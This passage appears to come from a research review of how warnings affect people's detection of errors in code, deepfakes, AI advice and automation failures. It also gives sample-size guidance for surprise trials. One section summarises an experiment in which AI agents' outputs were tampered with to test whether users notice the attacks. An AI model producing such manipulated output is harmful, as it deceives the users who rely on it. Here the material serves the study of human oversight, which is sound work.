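Something similar happens when developers write code. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018) studied how computer science students wrote code to store users' passwords. Of the 20 students who were not prompted to make the storage secure, only two attempted a secure solution. According to the summary in *Less is More*, none of the 20 succeeded, while 12 of another 20 who had explicit instructions achieved some level of security.

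Students might take more care in a paid job, or professionals might take less when they know the job is only a study. Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020) examined the second possibility in *Replication*. An earlier experiment had hired freelance developers for what looked like a real project, while the replication gave freelancers a similar task but told them it was a study. Secure code was submitted by 5 of the 21 freelancers who received no security prompt and 15 of the 22 who received one.

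Danilova and colleagues concluded that the deception had not made a large difference for this task. Researchers often worry that people behave differently just because they know they are in a study, but here that knowledge seems to have mattered much less than knowing what the study was about. The researchers compared two groups of freelancers they had recruited in different ways, so the comparison can only rule out a dramatic effect. It is still one of the few pieces of evidence that separate the effects of the two kinds of knowledge.

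The same research group later turned the task into a review. In *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2021), freelancers reviewed code that stored passwords insecurely, and half of them received a prompt about security. The prompt significantly increased their attention to security. Overall, almost half of the participants wanted to release the insecure code although they said they felt responsible for security, so feeling responsible is evidently not enough to make people look for security faults.

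### Deepfake videos

A deepfake is a video made or altered with AI so that a person appears to say or do something they never did. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) showed about 1,080 people in the UK five short videos each of the actor Tom Cruise. One group saw five genuine videos. A second group saw four of these and a well-known, highly polished deepfake, without a warning. The researchers then asked both groups whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. In the group that saw the deepfake, 32.9% said yes, compared with 34.1% in the group that saw only genuine videos.

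A third group saw the same five videos as the second, but the researchers first told them what deepfakes are and that at least one of the videos was a deepfake. When asked afterwards which videos were fake, only 21.6% chose the deepfake and no other video.

The 32.9% and 21.6% figures measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show that the warning made people worse. The 32.9% includes everyone who found anything odd in any of the five videos, and the video they picked out most often was genuine. Because slightly more people noticed something odd when none of the videos was a deepfake, the figure is no evidence that anyone detected the deepfake. The 21.6% is the share of people who judged all five videos correctly, which excludes anyone who picked out the deepfake but also doubted a genuine video.

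An ordinary hit rate for the warned group would be the share of participants whose choices included the deepfake. The published figures place it only between 22% and 67%, because 21.6% chose the deepfake alone and another 45% chose more than one video, which may or may not have included it. Among participants who chose exactly one video, 39% chose the deepfake, about twice what guessing would achieve. The warned participants therefore had some ability to recognise the deepfake, but 78% of them chose at least one genuine video.

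To measure the effect of the warning, the researchers would have needed to ask both groups the same question in the same way. For example, they could have asked the unwarned group after the last video which of the five, if any, were fake. That question would also have revealed the study's purpose, but only after people had finished watching.

Lewis and colleagues found that unwarned participants who had heard of deepfakes before the study were about 12 points more likely to report something out of the ordinary. But they were not significantly better at detecting whether a deepfake was present, since they also reported more oddities when every video was genuine. General awareness of a danger seems to have lowered their criterion without changing their sensitivity, unlike the specific warning in the email study.

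### More fakes, and a reminder that fakes exist

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, by Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, is a useful check on the idea that any hint of errors will raise the hit rate. In one of its experiments, 1,006 people judged whether 20 speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump were real or fabricated. For some participants 4 of the 20 were fabricated, and for others 16 were. Participants learned how many were fabricated, and whether their answers were right, only at the end.

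The share of fakes had no significant effect on overall accuracy. But when most of the speeches were fake, people were less inclined to call a speech fake, the opposite of what one might expect. Their accuracy was 5.8 percentage points lower on fake speeches and 7.2 points higher on real ones.

Groh and colleagues suggest that people do not expect so many fakes and say "fake" too rarely. This fits the finding by Anandpara and colleagues that people flagged about the same number of web pages however many were fraudulent. It also resembles Cox's result that, without feedback, people raise more false alarms when targets are rarer. Including many errors in a study therefore doesn't always inflate the hit rate, and may even lower it slightly if participants never learn whether they were right. All of these people knew that they were looking for fakes, however, so the experiment provides no evidence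 about people who have no idea that there might be any.

Another of the experiments came closer to that situation. Two hundred people saw, heard or read ten speeches, on average half of them fabricated, and wrote down what came to mind after each one. The instructions did not mention authenticity. Three researchers judged whether each comment expressed suspicion that the speech was fabricated. When the speeches were videos with sound, participants voiced suspicion of 32% of the fakes and 6% of the real ones. So these unwarned people could notice fakes, unlike those who watched the Tom Cruise videos. But they had to spend at least 30 seconds on each item and write about it, which probably made them more attentive than someone idly scrolling. The Cruise deepfake was also unusually good.

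The researchers also showed every participant an obvious fake, in which a man's face and glasses visibly transform. Half saw it before the speeches and half after. Seeing it first raised the rate of correct suspicion by 7.4 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057), and the rate of false suspicion by 6.3 points, which was clearly significant. Because the two rates rose by similar amounts, seeing the fake first seems to have made participants more willing to suspect any speech, more than it improved their judgement. Groh and colleagues instead connect the result with evidence that teaching people about manipulation helps them judge what to trust.

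Asking people directly whether a video is fake seems to improve detection much more than showing them an example of a fake. In a separate experiment in the same paper, participants had to say whether each video was real or fake. They correctly identified 72% of the same kind of fakes and wrongly rejected 14% of the real presidential speeches. By the standard formulas, that is a d′ of about 1.7, compared with 1.1 for participants who just wrote down their thoughts, and a criterion of about 0.2 instead of 1.0. Much of the difference may be because people who were suspicious didn't always write it down, and participants were not randomly assigned to the two experiments. Even so, an oversight study that asks "Is this output correct?" after every item probably gives a stronger warning than one that only lets participants come across an error.

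### From one session to months of work

Parsons and colleagues and the 2022 code-review experiment assigned the warning at random and measured both groups in the same way, so the difference between the groups is the effect of the warning. For the two planted code flaws, that effect was around 40 points, which is large enough to change an assessment of a review process. However, the effect of the warning is only the first part of the difference between results in studies and in the field.

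Which of the two groups is more like real reviewers depends on whether real reviewers are expected to look for security problems as part of their job. Three of the uninstructed reviewers in 2022 said they were not responsible for detecting the weak algorithm. The 2021 paper cites research on Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, which found that only about 1% of review comments concerned potential security flaws. That could mean reviewers there seldom think about security, or that the code seldom gives them reason to.

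All of these experiments also took place in one sitting. A participant reads the instruction, reviews 160 lines of code and leaves while the instruction is still fresh. A developer who reads the same instruction in a company handbook may have forgotten it a month later, or may have reviewed a hundred harmless changes by then and stopped expecting to find anything. But at least one reviewer seems to have remembered the bank's repeated emails. A company could find out whether regular reminders usually work by sending them to a random half of its reviewers and comparing the flaws each half catches over six months.

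## Experiments that warn people about an AI system's errors

People who oversee an AI system often also rely on its help, so a warning has to make them doubt something that makes their job easier. Four research groups have varied how strongly participants expected an AI system to make mistakes, then measured how many mistakes they caught. In one experiment, the rate of noticing mistakes was almost three times as high with the strongest warning as with the weakest. In another, a stronger warning did not help.

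### A disclaimer, a reminder and an interrupting alert

In *Are You Sure?*, the experiment with tampered AI agents, participants reported something unusual more often when the warning was harder to ignore: 8.6% of the time with the single disclaimer, 20.0% with the small warning beside every reply, and 25.0% with the dialog box. These figures include people who answered "unsure". The share who could also describe the problem correctly was 2.7% with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the dialog box.

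Everyone received one of the three notices, so the experiment has no unwarned group. The disclaimer group comes close, because only 24% of its members noticed the disclaimer. If those 24% did as well as people with the constant reminder, and the disclaimer had no effect on the rest, the unwarned rate would be (8.6% − 0.24 × 20%) / 0.76, or about 5%. If the disclaimer had no effect on anyone, the unwarned rate would be 8.6%.

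At work, a dialog box can appear at the right moment only if another system has already spotted the problem. The dialog box therefore gave people the equivalent of a detector's help, and they still caught only 25% of the problems. The constant reminder, with which they caught 20%, is a better test of the effect of expectation alone. The difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

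All the tasks contained an attack, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Some people who answered "yes" after a dialog box may have just found the dialog box unusual. The correct descriptions are better evidence that the warnings worked, since suspicion alone would rarely produce one. A sample questionnaire for one of the tasks ends by revealing that the output had been manipulated. If participants filled it in before their next task, all three groups were forewarned from then on, and even 8.6% is an overestimate for unsuspecting users.

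The group sizes are also unclear. The method description gives about 100 people per group, but the results list 183, 60 and 60, and only those sizes fit the overall rate of 14.1%. The percentages seem to count tasks rather than people, because the researchers report elsewhere that 85 participants (28%) noticed an attack. These problems don't eliminate the large gap between the disclaimer and the other two warnings, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

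### Learning halfway through that some work was wrong

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) changed people's expectations by showing them their own results. Thirty-six programmers each used an AI coding agent for six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with an error that made an automatic check fail, and one with a "silent" defect that passed the check. In one task, the silent defect was that the code added up members' charges but didn't subtract refunds. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions, so participants had some warning from the start. They also wore gaze-tracking glasses, so they were almost certainly aware that they were in a study.

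After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had turned out. Participants then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects (51.4%), up from 10 of 36 (27.8%) in the first round. With so few cases, the true gain could be anywhere from about two percentage points to over 40.

Seeing their results may have led participants to expect hidden defects. But by the second round they had also practised with the agent and had three chances to learn what its mistakes looked like. Every group saw its results before the second round, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of expectation from that of practice. One participant's account supports expectation as an explanation. After failing a task that had seemed fine, this person suspected that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly.

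On the other hand, participants' confidence in their solutions to these tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5, which is odd if they had come to expect hidden defects. In both rounds, they did some checking of their own on just over 90% of the tasks with a silent defect. In the second round, their checks were more often relevant to the task (63% against 50%) and more often produced evidence of the defect (57% against 42%), though either difference could be due to chance.

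Participants improved most clearly at recognising the defect once they had produced evidence of it, doing so in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. Practice would explain this, but so would a new willingness to take odd results seriously. Researchers could test which explanation is right by showing only half of the participants their results.

Whatever the cause, the 39% average over both rounds mixes results from newcomers with results from people who have just learned that passing the checks proves little, so it describes neither. Any study that repeats errors within a session and reports a single hit rate has the same problem.

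### General warnings about a diagnostic assistant

Most AI products carry a much milder warning than an interrupting alert or a list of one's own failures. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested mild warnings in three experiments from the University of Deusto in Spain. Volunteers played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common.

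A simulated AI system gave a recommendation for each of the first 60 pictures. It was wrong on ten of them, all with the same narrow majority of 60% to 40%. None of the first ten recommendations was wrong, so that participants would not start with a poor impression of the AI. Participants then classified another 25 pictures on their own, which showed whether they had adopted the system's bias and would keep making its mistake.

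In the first experiment, some of the 175 students were told that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, others were told that 80% were correct, and the rest were given no figure. The three groups followed the wrong advice 13%, 20% and 29% of the time, respectively. The "20% wrong" group differed reliably from the group without a figure only in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures, and the difference between the two wordings could be due to chance. The experiment therefore supports telling people the error rate, but is weak evidence that the wording matters.

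In the second experiment, 198 people recruited online read that AI diagnostic systems can help reduce human error. Half also read that such systems are "not infallible" and can be biased. The warned participants followed the AI's wrong advice about 17% of the time and the others about 30%. Once the AI was gone, the warned participants repeated its mistake in about 14% of the relevant cases and the others in 28%, so the warning roughly halved the bias that people took over from the AI.

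The third experiment repeated this with 243 people, including a group that never saw any recommendations. This time the warning made little difference while the AI was on. Warned participants followed 32% of the wrong advice, and unwarned participants followed 35%. The group without an AI misclassified only 4% of the same pictures. After the AI was switched off, the error rates were 15% for the warned group, 24% for the unwarned group and 6% for the group that never had an AI.

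Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning again protected people from adopting the AI's bias, because only the unwarned group still differed reliably from the group without an AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ reliably from each other, so the evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it sounds.

The second and third experiments do not conflict. While the AI was on, the warning reduced errors by about 12 points in one and 3 in the other, but the smaller result is compatible with anything from 9 points of harm to 15 points of benefit. The average of the two, weighted by their precision, is a benefit of about 9 points, with a plausible range of 1 to 16. That is much less than the roughly 40 points that an instruction to look for security issues added in code review. One likely reason is that the Deusto participants already knew what to look for, so a warning could make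 them more careful but could not give them a new kind of check.

### An instruction to stay sceptical

*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) found no benefit from urging people more strongly to doubt an AI. In four experiments at Paderborn University in Germany, 131 people sorted images into two categories. Some sorted geometric shapes by a rule they had to work out from examples, and others separated real photographs from AI-generated ones. Participants did this alone in one session and with advice from a simulated AI in another. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks of 24, before returning to 90% for the last 72.

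All participants read that the AI was good at the task but could make errors. Half also read that these errors can be obvious to people and that human intuition is a useful guide to the less obvious ones. The researchers advised this half to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The study therefore compares a mild warning with a stronger one and has no unwarned group.

Peters and Scharlau measured how well participants told the two kinds of image apart. With the AI's advice, sensitivity (d-prime) rose by 0.85 for people given the sceptical instruction and by 0.89 for the others. The sceptical group gained slightly less (about 0.13) from correct advice, and wrong advice harmed both groups about equally.

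The researchers conclude that the instruction worsened performance, but the loss was small and statistically credible only when the advice was correct. Only one of the four experiments, in which people sorted shapes in the laboratory, showed the benefit the researchers had expected. A safer conclusion is that the instruction did not help and made people a little too ready to ignore good advice.

### Why the results disagree

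The Deusto and Paderborn results are easier to compare if rejecting wrong advice counts as a hit and rejecting correct advice as a false alarm:

| Experiment | Hit rate, comparison group | Hit rate, warned group | False alarms, comparison group | False alarms, warned group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, "20% wrong" | 71% | 87% | 1% | 2% |
| Vicente and Matute, general warning | 70% | 83% | 1% | 2% |
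| Vicente and Matute, general warning repeated | 65% | 68% | 1% | 1% |
| Peters and Scharlau, sceptical instruction | 54% | 56% | 14% | 15% |

Both groups of researchers counted false alarms, so neglecting them cannot explain why the groups disagree. The Deusto participants' extra hits did not come with many false alarms. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), a study of text that language models had made up, found a similarly selective effect. A warning lowered people's accuracy ratings for made-up text but not for genuine text. Its participants knew that the texts could include invented content, so even those without the warning may have been partly forewarned.

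The Paderborn participants are unlikely to have overlooked the instruction, because the researchers explained the AI's abilities in person in the laboratory and had online participants summarise the instructions. Overlooking the warning is a much better explanation for the low rate in the disclaimer group of *Are You Sure?*.

Even people who notice a warning may not become more wary. In *Are You Sure?*, participants who missed the attack despite a reminder or a dialog box often said afterwards that they trusted AI more. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". These participants seem to have taken the warning as a sign that somebody was protecting them.

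The specificity of the warnings also doesn't easily explain the disagreement. The Paderborn instruction was more detailed than the general Deusto warning but achieved less. But its extra detail was about how to behave, not which images the AI would get wrong. In the other experiments, the warnings that came with large gains did reveal something about the errors. The dialog box showed people when to look, and the first-round results showed programmers that code could pass every check and still be wrong.

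The best explanation for the differing results is whether people could tell for themselves that the advice was wrong. In the third Deusto experiment, people working alone misclassified 4% of the pictures that the AI got wrong, and hardly any of the clearer ones. The AI was wrong on 17% of all pictures, so participants who relied on their own judgment usually did better than the AI. In Paderborn, people working alone had an average d-prime of 0.95 (roughly 68% correct answers), while the AI was right about 80% of the time. A participant there who responded to the warning by overruling the AI more often would usually have become less accurate.

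The same pattern appears within *Are You Sure?*. For a cover letter, which was easy to check, 6% of people noticed a problem when shown the disclaimer and 40% when shown the dialog box. For answers from a web search, the figures were 10% and 50%. But for travel plans and emails, which took more work to check, the dialog box raised the rate only from 8% or 9% to 15%. Among the silent programming defects, participants fixed the one that ignored refunds in 9 of 12 cases, but fixed another, which wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable, in only 1 of 12.

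People who have been warned can still follow wrong advice that they are able to check. The task in the third Deusto experiment was as easy as in the second, yet the warned participants followed almost a third of the wrong advice. Over 80% of participants in both AI-assisted groups said afterwards that they had detected errors in the recommendations, so most people did not need a warning to know that the AI could be wrong, but they did not act on that knowledge every time.

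The Deusto and Paderborn experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and instructions. A better test would give every participant both easy and hard items and warn a random half of the participants. If people's ability to check the AI's output explains the difference in results, the warning should increase hits on the easy items and mostly add false alarms on the hard ones.

### How long the effect of a warning lasts

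Repeating a warning may not stop its effect from fading. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of people using advice from language models, attached the same disclaimer to every piece of advice in one condition. The paper suggests that such disclaimers may work best for new users or short sessions, because people learn to ignore repeated warnings that turn out to be unfounded. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) also suggests that people may stop noticing a standard disclaimer after seeing it many times. Both ideas are plausible hypotheses rather than findings.

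An AI's mistakes can also act as warnings. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues conducted before their experiment, one person said that discovering an AI had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". The experiment was also a small test of how long such alertness lasts. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

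This looks like a warning that wears off after a single success, but the evidence is very weak because the 11 cases came from only six people. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, so two or three weak programmers among the six could account for much of the difference. The researchers did adjust for task difficulty, and they call the result suggestive.

The counts also contain a small discrepancy. Participants overall reportedly fixed 38.9% of silent defects before a visible failure in the same round and 40% after one. The 40% implies 14 fixes in 35 cases, but the two groups' counts, 12 and 1, add up to 13. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, that group's result becomes 2 of 11, and the p-value on Fisher's exact test (a standard test for small counts) rises from 0.02 to about 0.14.

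Even at face value, the 1 in 11 (9%) is too low to be explained by the effect of a visible failure wearing off alone. If the failure made people more careful and that effect then faded, their rate should have returned to about 39%, where it was before the failure. Either a correct result after a failure reassured people so much that they became less careful than before, or the six participants were unlucky or unskilled.

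In the Deusto experiments, the benefit of the warning did not consistently fade within a session. It grew in the first experiment, because participants who were not given an error rate followed more of the wrong advice as they went on, while those who knew that 20% of the advice was wrong stayed about as careful as at the start. In the second, the benefit stayed roughly constant. In the third, both AI-assisted groups followed more of the wrong advice in the second half, but the warning had made little difference to begin with.

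In Paderborn, a long run of bad advice changed participants' opinion of the AI more than their use of it. They reported less trust and more distrust as its accuracy fell, and neither rating recovered when the advice improved. Peters and Scharlau had expected this experience to make people better at rejecting wrong advice, but average sensitivity was about 2.0 both before and after the bad run.

These sessions were all short, lasting about 15 minutes in the online Deusto experiments and about 40 minutes in *Are You Sure?*. *Are You Sure?* calls for studies that follow users inside organisations for weeks or months. Deusto participants saw at most a few dozen pictures between wrong recommendations, while someone who oversees a reliable AI system at work may see hundreds of correct outputs between errors.

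## Surprise trials and the first failure of a reliable system

In most of the AI experiments above, each participant encountered several errors, so anyone who caught one had reason to expect more. A surprise trial avoids this by including only one unannounced event in an ordinary task. The researcher asks participants afterward what they noticed. In the insurance example, a reviewer might approve nineteen accurate summaries and then receive one that describes the wrong patient.

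Each participant provides only one clean observation, because once a researcher asks her whether anything looked odd, she will watch for oddities, even if she missed the first one. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats only the first unexpected event as a true surprise. After that, people divide their attention between doing the task and watching for another surprise.

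Planting two faults at once doesn't solve the problem. A reviewer with an independent 50% chance of noticing each fault has a 75% chance of noticing at least one. Hults and colleagues reviewed 14 medical papers on missed surprises and found that the most common difficulty was the use of several "unexpected" events in one study.

Noticing an unexpected error may require different abilities from finding one that a reviewer has been told to expect. Hults and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 38 articles that found little connection between people's scores on standard cognitive tests and whether they notice unexpected objects, although such scores do predict how well people deliberately divide their attention. If the same is true of oversight, an organisation that selects reviewers by testing them on errors they have been told to expect may not choose the people who are best at noticing unexpected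 ones.

### What people miss while doing something else

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while attending to something else. In the best-known demonstration, *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999), observers watched a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs and counted one team's passes. After about 45 seconds, a woman with an open umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the game for five seconds. Of 192 observers, 54% noticed.

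That average covers sixteen versions of the experiment with 12 observers each, and the share who noticed the intruder ranged from 8% to 100% across versions. When observers only had to count passes, 64% noticed it, compared with 45% when they kept separate counts of bounced and aerial passes. The gorilla was black, and 58% of those following the black team noticed it, compared with 27% of those following the white team.

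Simons and Chabris adapted their method from the psychologist Ulric Neisser, whose experiments in the 1970s also found that many people missed the woman with the umbrella. They replicated that result, but not Neisser's report that the intruder's similarity to the team made little difference. If similarity also matters in documents, a reviewer looking for wrong dates may notice a wrong amount more easily than a missing paragraph.

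Hults and colleagues describe a gorilla experiment that Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) ran with radiologists. Twenty-four radiologists searched five sets of chest scans for lung nodules (small abnormal growths). The last set contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the 24 missed it. More than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. All 25 participants without medical training also missed it.

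A larger study by de Cassai and colleagues, also in the review, hid a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray. Only 34 of 699 anaesthetists and trainees (4.9%) reported it. This probably understates how many noticed it, because the survey only invited comments on the case at the end, and some people may have seen the gorilla without mentioning it.

How specifically a researcher asks about a surprise can change the result considerably. In one experiment in the review, 32 surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model head that contained a stray screw and a displaced optic nerve. Only four said they had noticed anything unusual, but 13 said yes when asked specifically about the screw or the nerve. Some may have forgotten until the question reminded them, and others may have said yes because the question suggested it. In the basketball experiment, by contrast, only one person who answered no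 to the general question changed their answer when asked more specific ones. Including a group that sees no surprise, as the Tom Cruise deepfake experiment did, would show how many people say yes anyway.

Experience helps in some of these experiments and hurts in others. In a simulated traffic stop described by Hults and colleagues, 58% of police trainees but only 33% of experienced officers missed a gun on the dashboard. But Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print. This is probably because experts learn to ignore what doesn't matter to their task, and a gun matters to a police officer's job while a gorilla has no bearing on whether two fingerprints match. An error in an AI system's output is more like the gun, so a skilled overseer would probably miss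 less than the gorilla figures suggest.

Even so, experts miss things that matter. In another study in the review, 50 radiologists looked for lung nodules in a series of scans. The last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Of the radiologists, 66% missed the mass and 30% missed the lymph nodes.

The review also mentions a comparison in which the warning specified what to look for. Radiologists routinely reading brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions found lesions in 39 of them (65%). Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients (about 93%). Different people did the two readings, and every patient had a lesion, so the comparison could not measure false alarms in healthy patients. The 28-point gap is still a useful indication of how much a specific instruction can help trained people looking at real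 cases.

Researchers can also hide surprises in text. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) asked physicians to interpret four written radiology reports, one of which contained either a medical finding in the wrong place or a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*. This design would transfer easily to AI-written summaries. The misplaced finding is the better model because it resembles a mistake an AI system might make.

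### Whether knowing about one surprise reveals another

By 2010 the gorilla video was so famous that Simons could use it to test the effect of forewarning. He made a new version in which a gorilla again walked through the game. This time, the curtain behind the players also changed colour and one player in black left. Time (2010) reports that he analysed the answers of 64 viewers, 23 of whom knew about the original experiment. All 23 spotted the gorilla, compared with 18 of the other 41 (44%).

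Knowing about the gorilla did not help with the other two changes. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Expecting the unexpected does not improve one's chances of seeing it*, 17% of the viewers who knew about the original noticed at least one of them, against 29% of those who did not. (Time says that none of the 41 noticed the colour change or the player's departure. That contradicts the 29%, unless the magazine meant that nobody noticed both.)

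The difference between 17% and 29% was not statistically significant, and with so few viewers the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 33 points to a gain of about 9. A large general benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. Viewers were also not randomly assigned, since those who knew the video had come across it on their own. Time's writer objected that the curtain and the departing player were minor details that a viewer busy counting passes had no reason to notice.

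An earlier experiment by Neisser and Becklen seems to show the opposite. Their 24 participants saw four unexpected events in succession, and those who noticed one were more likely to notice later ones. But some participants may have been more observant throughout, which would produce the same pattern without any effect of forewarning.

Simons's result fits the idea that a warning gives people something new to look for. Viewers who expected a gorilla looked for one and always found it, but expecting it gave them no reason to watch the curtain.

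### When a reliable system fails for the first time

Unlike the gorilla in the basketball video, which is unrelated to the viewers' task, a failure of an automated system is what its supervisor is there to catch. The failure may still surprise the supervisor if the system has worked well for long enough. The first-failure effect is the tendency to handle a system's first failure worse than later ones.

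Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, used a flight simulation that involved steering, managing fuel and monitoring the engines. Participants who did all three at once were worse at noticing a single failure of the automation than at noticing engine faults when they controlled the engines manually. More of them caught the automation failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. Participants who only monitored the engines did equally well early and late.

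The timing result means researchers can raise the hit rate just by placing the fault soon after the instructions. A fault near the end of the session is probably the fairer test for an overseer who has other work to do.

Expectation can change how well people detect a single failure even if their experience of the system is the same. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) had people manage simulated air traffic with automation that missed one conflict between aircraft. Instructions led participants to expect either high or low reliability at the moment of the miss. Participants who expected low reliability detected the miss better, although the automation had not failed before for either group. A study that describes its AI system as error-prone may therefore get a higher hit rate than one that describes the same system as excellent.

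Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) ran the clearest experiment comparing first and second failures, reported in *Misuse of automation*. They trained 88 engineering students to supervise the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. Whenever a fault occurred, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis, which the students could check against instrument readings before accepting it. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. This was its first mistake for half the students and its second for the rest, who had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start.

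At the first failure, 9 of 44 students (20%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. At the second, 2 of 44 (5%) did, so the hit rate rose from 80% to 95%. The two groups had spent about the same time with the aid, so practice is unlikely to explain the gain, though the second group had also had a chance to learn what a wrong diagnosis looks like. With these numbers, the true gain could be from about 2 to 29 percentage points.

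The researchers had told all the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check. So experiencing a failure seems to have an effect beyond that of a clear warning. The 80% may be high for a first failure, since 20% to 75% of participants accepted the first wrong diagnosis in earlier experiments with the same kind of task.

Among students who had not seen a failure, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones and only 3 of 22 after twenty, although the researchers had expected a longer run of correct diagnoses to make students more complacent. These numbers are too small to show that a long reliable run helps students catch an error, but they suggest that a first failure after a short run can be about as good a test as one after two hours, which would save researchers a lot of time.

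The early failure also had a lasting effect on behaviour. Students who had experienced it checked 97% of the relevant readings over the next twenty correct diagnoses, compared with 92% for the others, and the gap persisted even as their trust in the aid recovered. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, instead predicts that drivers monitor the system more after a failure and then slowly relax as it works reliably again. Both could be true, since two hours in a laboratory may be too short for a habit of checking to wear off.

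Some students checked the readings without taking them in. Of the 11 who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed, but four of them could not correctly recall what the readings showed. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been far too low. So even if a log shows that a reviewer opened the doctor's letter, she may not have compared it with the summary.

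### How many people a surprise trial needs

With one observation per person, a surprise trial needs many people. The number required to estimate a hit rate p to within a margin E, with 95% confidence, is about:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

For a hit rate near 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 people. A study of 30 people has a margin of about 18 points. Simons and Chabris had 12 viewers for the version in which the gorilla stops and thumps its chest. Half of them noticed it, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from roughly a quarter to three-quarters.

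Comparing a warned group with an unwarned one takes more people, because both rates are uncertain. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂ and their average is p̄, the number needed in each group is about:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance (its "power") of detecting a real difference.

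| True hit rates | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 60% | 23 |
| 30% and 50% | 93 |
| 40% and 50% | about 390 |

Halving the difference to be detected from 20 points to 10 roughly quadruples the number of people needed. A surprise trial can therefore detect an effect as large as the 40 points in the code-review experiment with a fairly small sample, but it needs a much larger one to detect a modest effect. Telling 30% from 50% would take 186 radiologists, nearly eight times as many as Drew, Võ and Wolfe tested. Detecting a gain from 80% to 95% takes about 76 people per group, and Reichenbach and colleagues had 44 students per group. Ding, Simons and colleagues (2024) needed 1,700 people for the four experiments in *Are Familiar Objects More Likely to Be Noticed*.

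Researchers prefer to repeat errors because each participant then provides more data. Ten people who each review ten faulty summaries produce 100 judgements, though these are less informative about the wider population than judgements from 100 different people. Repetition also lets researchers study how one person's responses vary. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* gives this as a reason for repeating failures, but warns that participants who keep seeing the same few failures may become highly practised at responding to them.

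### A surprise followed by a warning

A paired design combines the two approaches. Each participant first gets a surprise trial. The researcher then warns them that there will be errors and gives them a block of further items, some of them faulty. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in ability between groups, and the warned block can contain as many errors as the researcher likes.

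Suppose that 30% of reviewers catch the surprise error and that their average hit rate in the warned block is 70%. Some of the 40-point difference may come from practice rather than forewarning, because the warned block always comes second. Researchers usually control for practice by reversing the order for half the participants, but that is impossible here because putting the warned block first would ruin the surprise.

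Practice can make people much more likely to notice an unexpected event. In one of Neisser's experiments, which Simons and Chabris recount, only 6 of 28 people (21%) noticed the woman with the umbrella. When participants had first practised on two similar videos without her, 48% did. They had received no warning, yet the gain was as large as many that studies attribute to warnings. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, a study of people monitoring security cameras, gives the usual explanation that practice makes the main task less demanding and leaves more attention for the unexpected. Long sessions could have the opposite effect, as the late failures in Molloy and Parasuraman's study suggest.

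The researcher can solve this by adding a second group that reviews the same number of items, all correct, and then sees its surprise error when the first group begins the warned block. If 45% of the second group catch the error, then 15 of the 40 points come from practice and 25 from the warning and from having already encountered an error. The researcher should also rotate the faulty items, so that the surprise error for some participants appears in the warned block for others. Otherwise, the surprise error may simply be harder to spot than the warned ones.

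Adding the extra group offsets much of the reduction in participants, since estimating its 45% rate takes about as many people as estimating any other surprise rate. A researcher who can't add the group could still report the paired result as the combined effect of warning and practice.

### Checking whether the surprise worked

Before researchers reveal a study's purpose, they ask participants whether they had guessed it. In *Inattentional Blindness and Individual Differences in Cognitive Abilities*, 3 of 198 people said they had expected an extra object in one task, and 13 of 198 said so in another. The researchers excluded these participants.

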